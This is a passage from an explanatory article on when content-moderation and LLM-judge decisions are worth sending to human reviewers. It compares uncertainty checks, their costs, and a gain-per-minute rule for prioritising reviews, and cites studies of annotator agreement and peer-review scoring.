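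With GPT-6 Astra, the extra calls would cost more than five times as much as all 20,000 reviews, so no plausible improvement in ranking would justify them. With JEV, the extra calls are nearly free but may catch few errors. On 1,293 pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it made 33 errors. Reversing the order changed only three verdicts, so the second call could have caught at most three of those errors.

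The gains were similarly small for older networks. On hate speech, Andersen and Maalej compared one pass with 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout and with an ensemble of five networks. For DistilBERT, a compact language model, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.895 with one pass, 0.916 with dropout and 0.914 with the ensemble. For the simplest of their three networks, the AUROCs of the three methods differed by at most 0.007.

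A team can find out cheaply whether its model is more like JEV or Gemini 3.1 Pro by drawing a random sample of a few thousand posts that the model classified with high confidence, making the extra calls only on those, and having people label them. If flips are rare, or the model is wrong on them no more often than on other posts with the same confidence, the team has no reason to pay for extra calls on all traffic. If flips are common and the model is often wrong on them, the team can limit the extra calls to the range of confidence where the sample's flips occur. For example, all of JEV's confident flips had a confidence below 0.99.

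The money may do more good spent on second opinions for doubtful cases than on checks of confident ones. At the prices above, one call to GPT-6 Astra costs about 1/44 as much as a review. On the 1,106 judgements in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with a confidence below 0.9, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0%. On the hardest dataset, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors but got nine cases wrong that JEV had right. Both models got the other 15 cases wrong, so a person would have to find those errors.

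### Limited time and fallible reviewers

The cost rule so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer errs with probability $\delta$, a review lowers the chance of error only from $e$ to $\delta$, so it pays when $(e-\delta)\,c_e > c_r$. When reviewers have less time than there are worthwhile cases, they should start with the cases that gain most per minute. For a review that takes $t$ minutes, that gain is

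$$\frac{(e-\delta)\,c_e}{t}$$

| Post | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Minutes | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat | 10% | 5% | $100 | 2 | $2.50 |
| Slur in a new spelling | 30% | 2% | $5 | 1 | $1.40 |
| Borderline spam | 50% | 5% | $1 | 0.5 | $0.90 |
| Sarcastic political post | 45% | 40% | $5 | 1 | $0.25 |

A list sorted by the chance of error would put the spam first, the sarcastic post second and the threat last, while a list sorted by gain would put the threat first and the sarcastic post last.

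Reviewers tend to err more on the cases that an uncertainty score selects. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90.2% of the annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the models had judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs that the models had declined to judge. If the majority is the standard, a single reviewer would get nearly one in five of the declined pairs wrong, about twice the rate on the others.

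Adding reviewers improves decisions only gradually on the most contested posts. If reviewers are split 60–40 on a post, replacing one reviewer with a vote of three raises the chance of matching the majority only from 60% to 65%. A platform may still want a panel for such posts, so that the outcome depends less on who is on duty, but it shouldn't expect many corrections.

A reviewer also adds less when the model could already predict their answer. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this in peer review, where language models score ten aspects of a conference paper and people score only a few. A statistical model then predicts the paper's average rating from all the scores. The simplest form of their rule prioritizes aspects where the human score varies in ways that the language model's score doesn't predict and that affect the overall rating.

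Predictions using three aspects chosen by this rule were about as accurate as predictions using all ten, even when the human scores came from a single reviewer. Rules based on disagreement, or on an aspect's importance alone, did substantially worse. A language model that scores every paper two points too high constantly disagrees with people, but anyone who knows the bias can subtract it without asking a reviewer. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human scores from published reviews, so fresh answers from reviewers might be less informative.

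A guard model that flags every friendly use of a reclaimed slur is a similar case. Reviewers can see the pattern in the first few dozen examples. After that, the team gains more by changing the instructions or training data than by sending each new example to a person.
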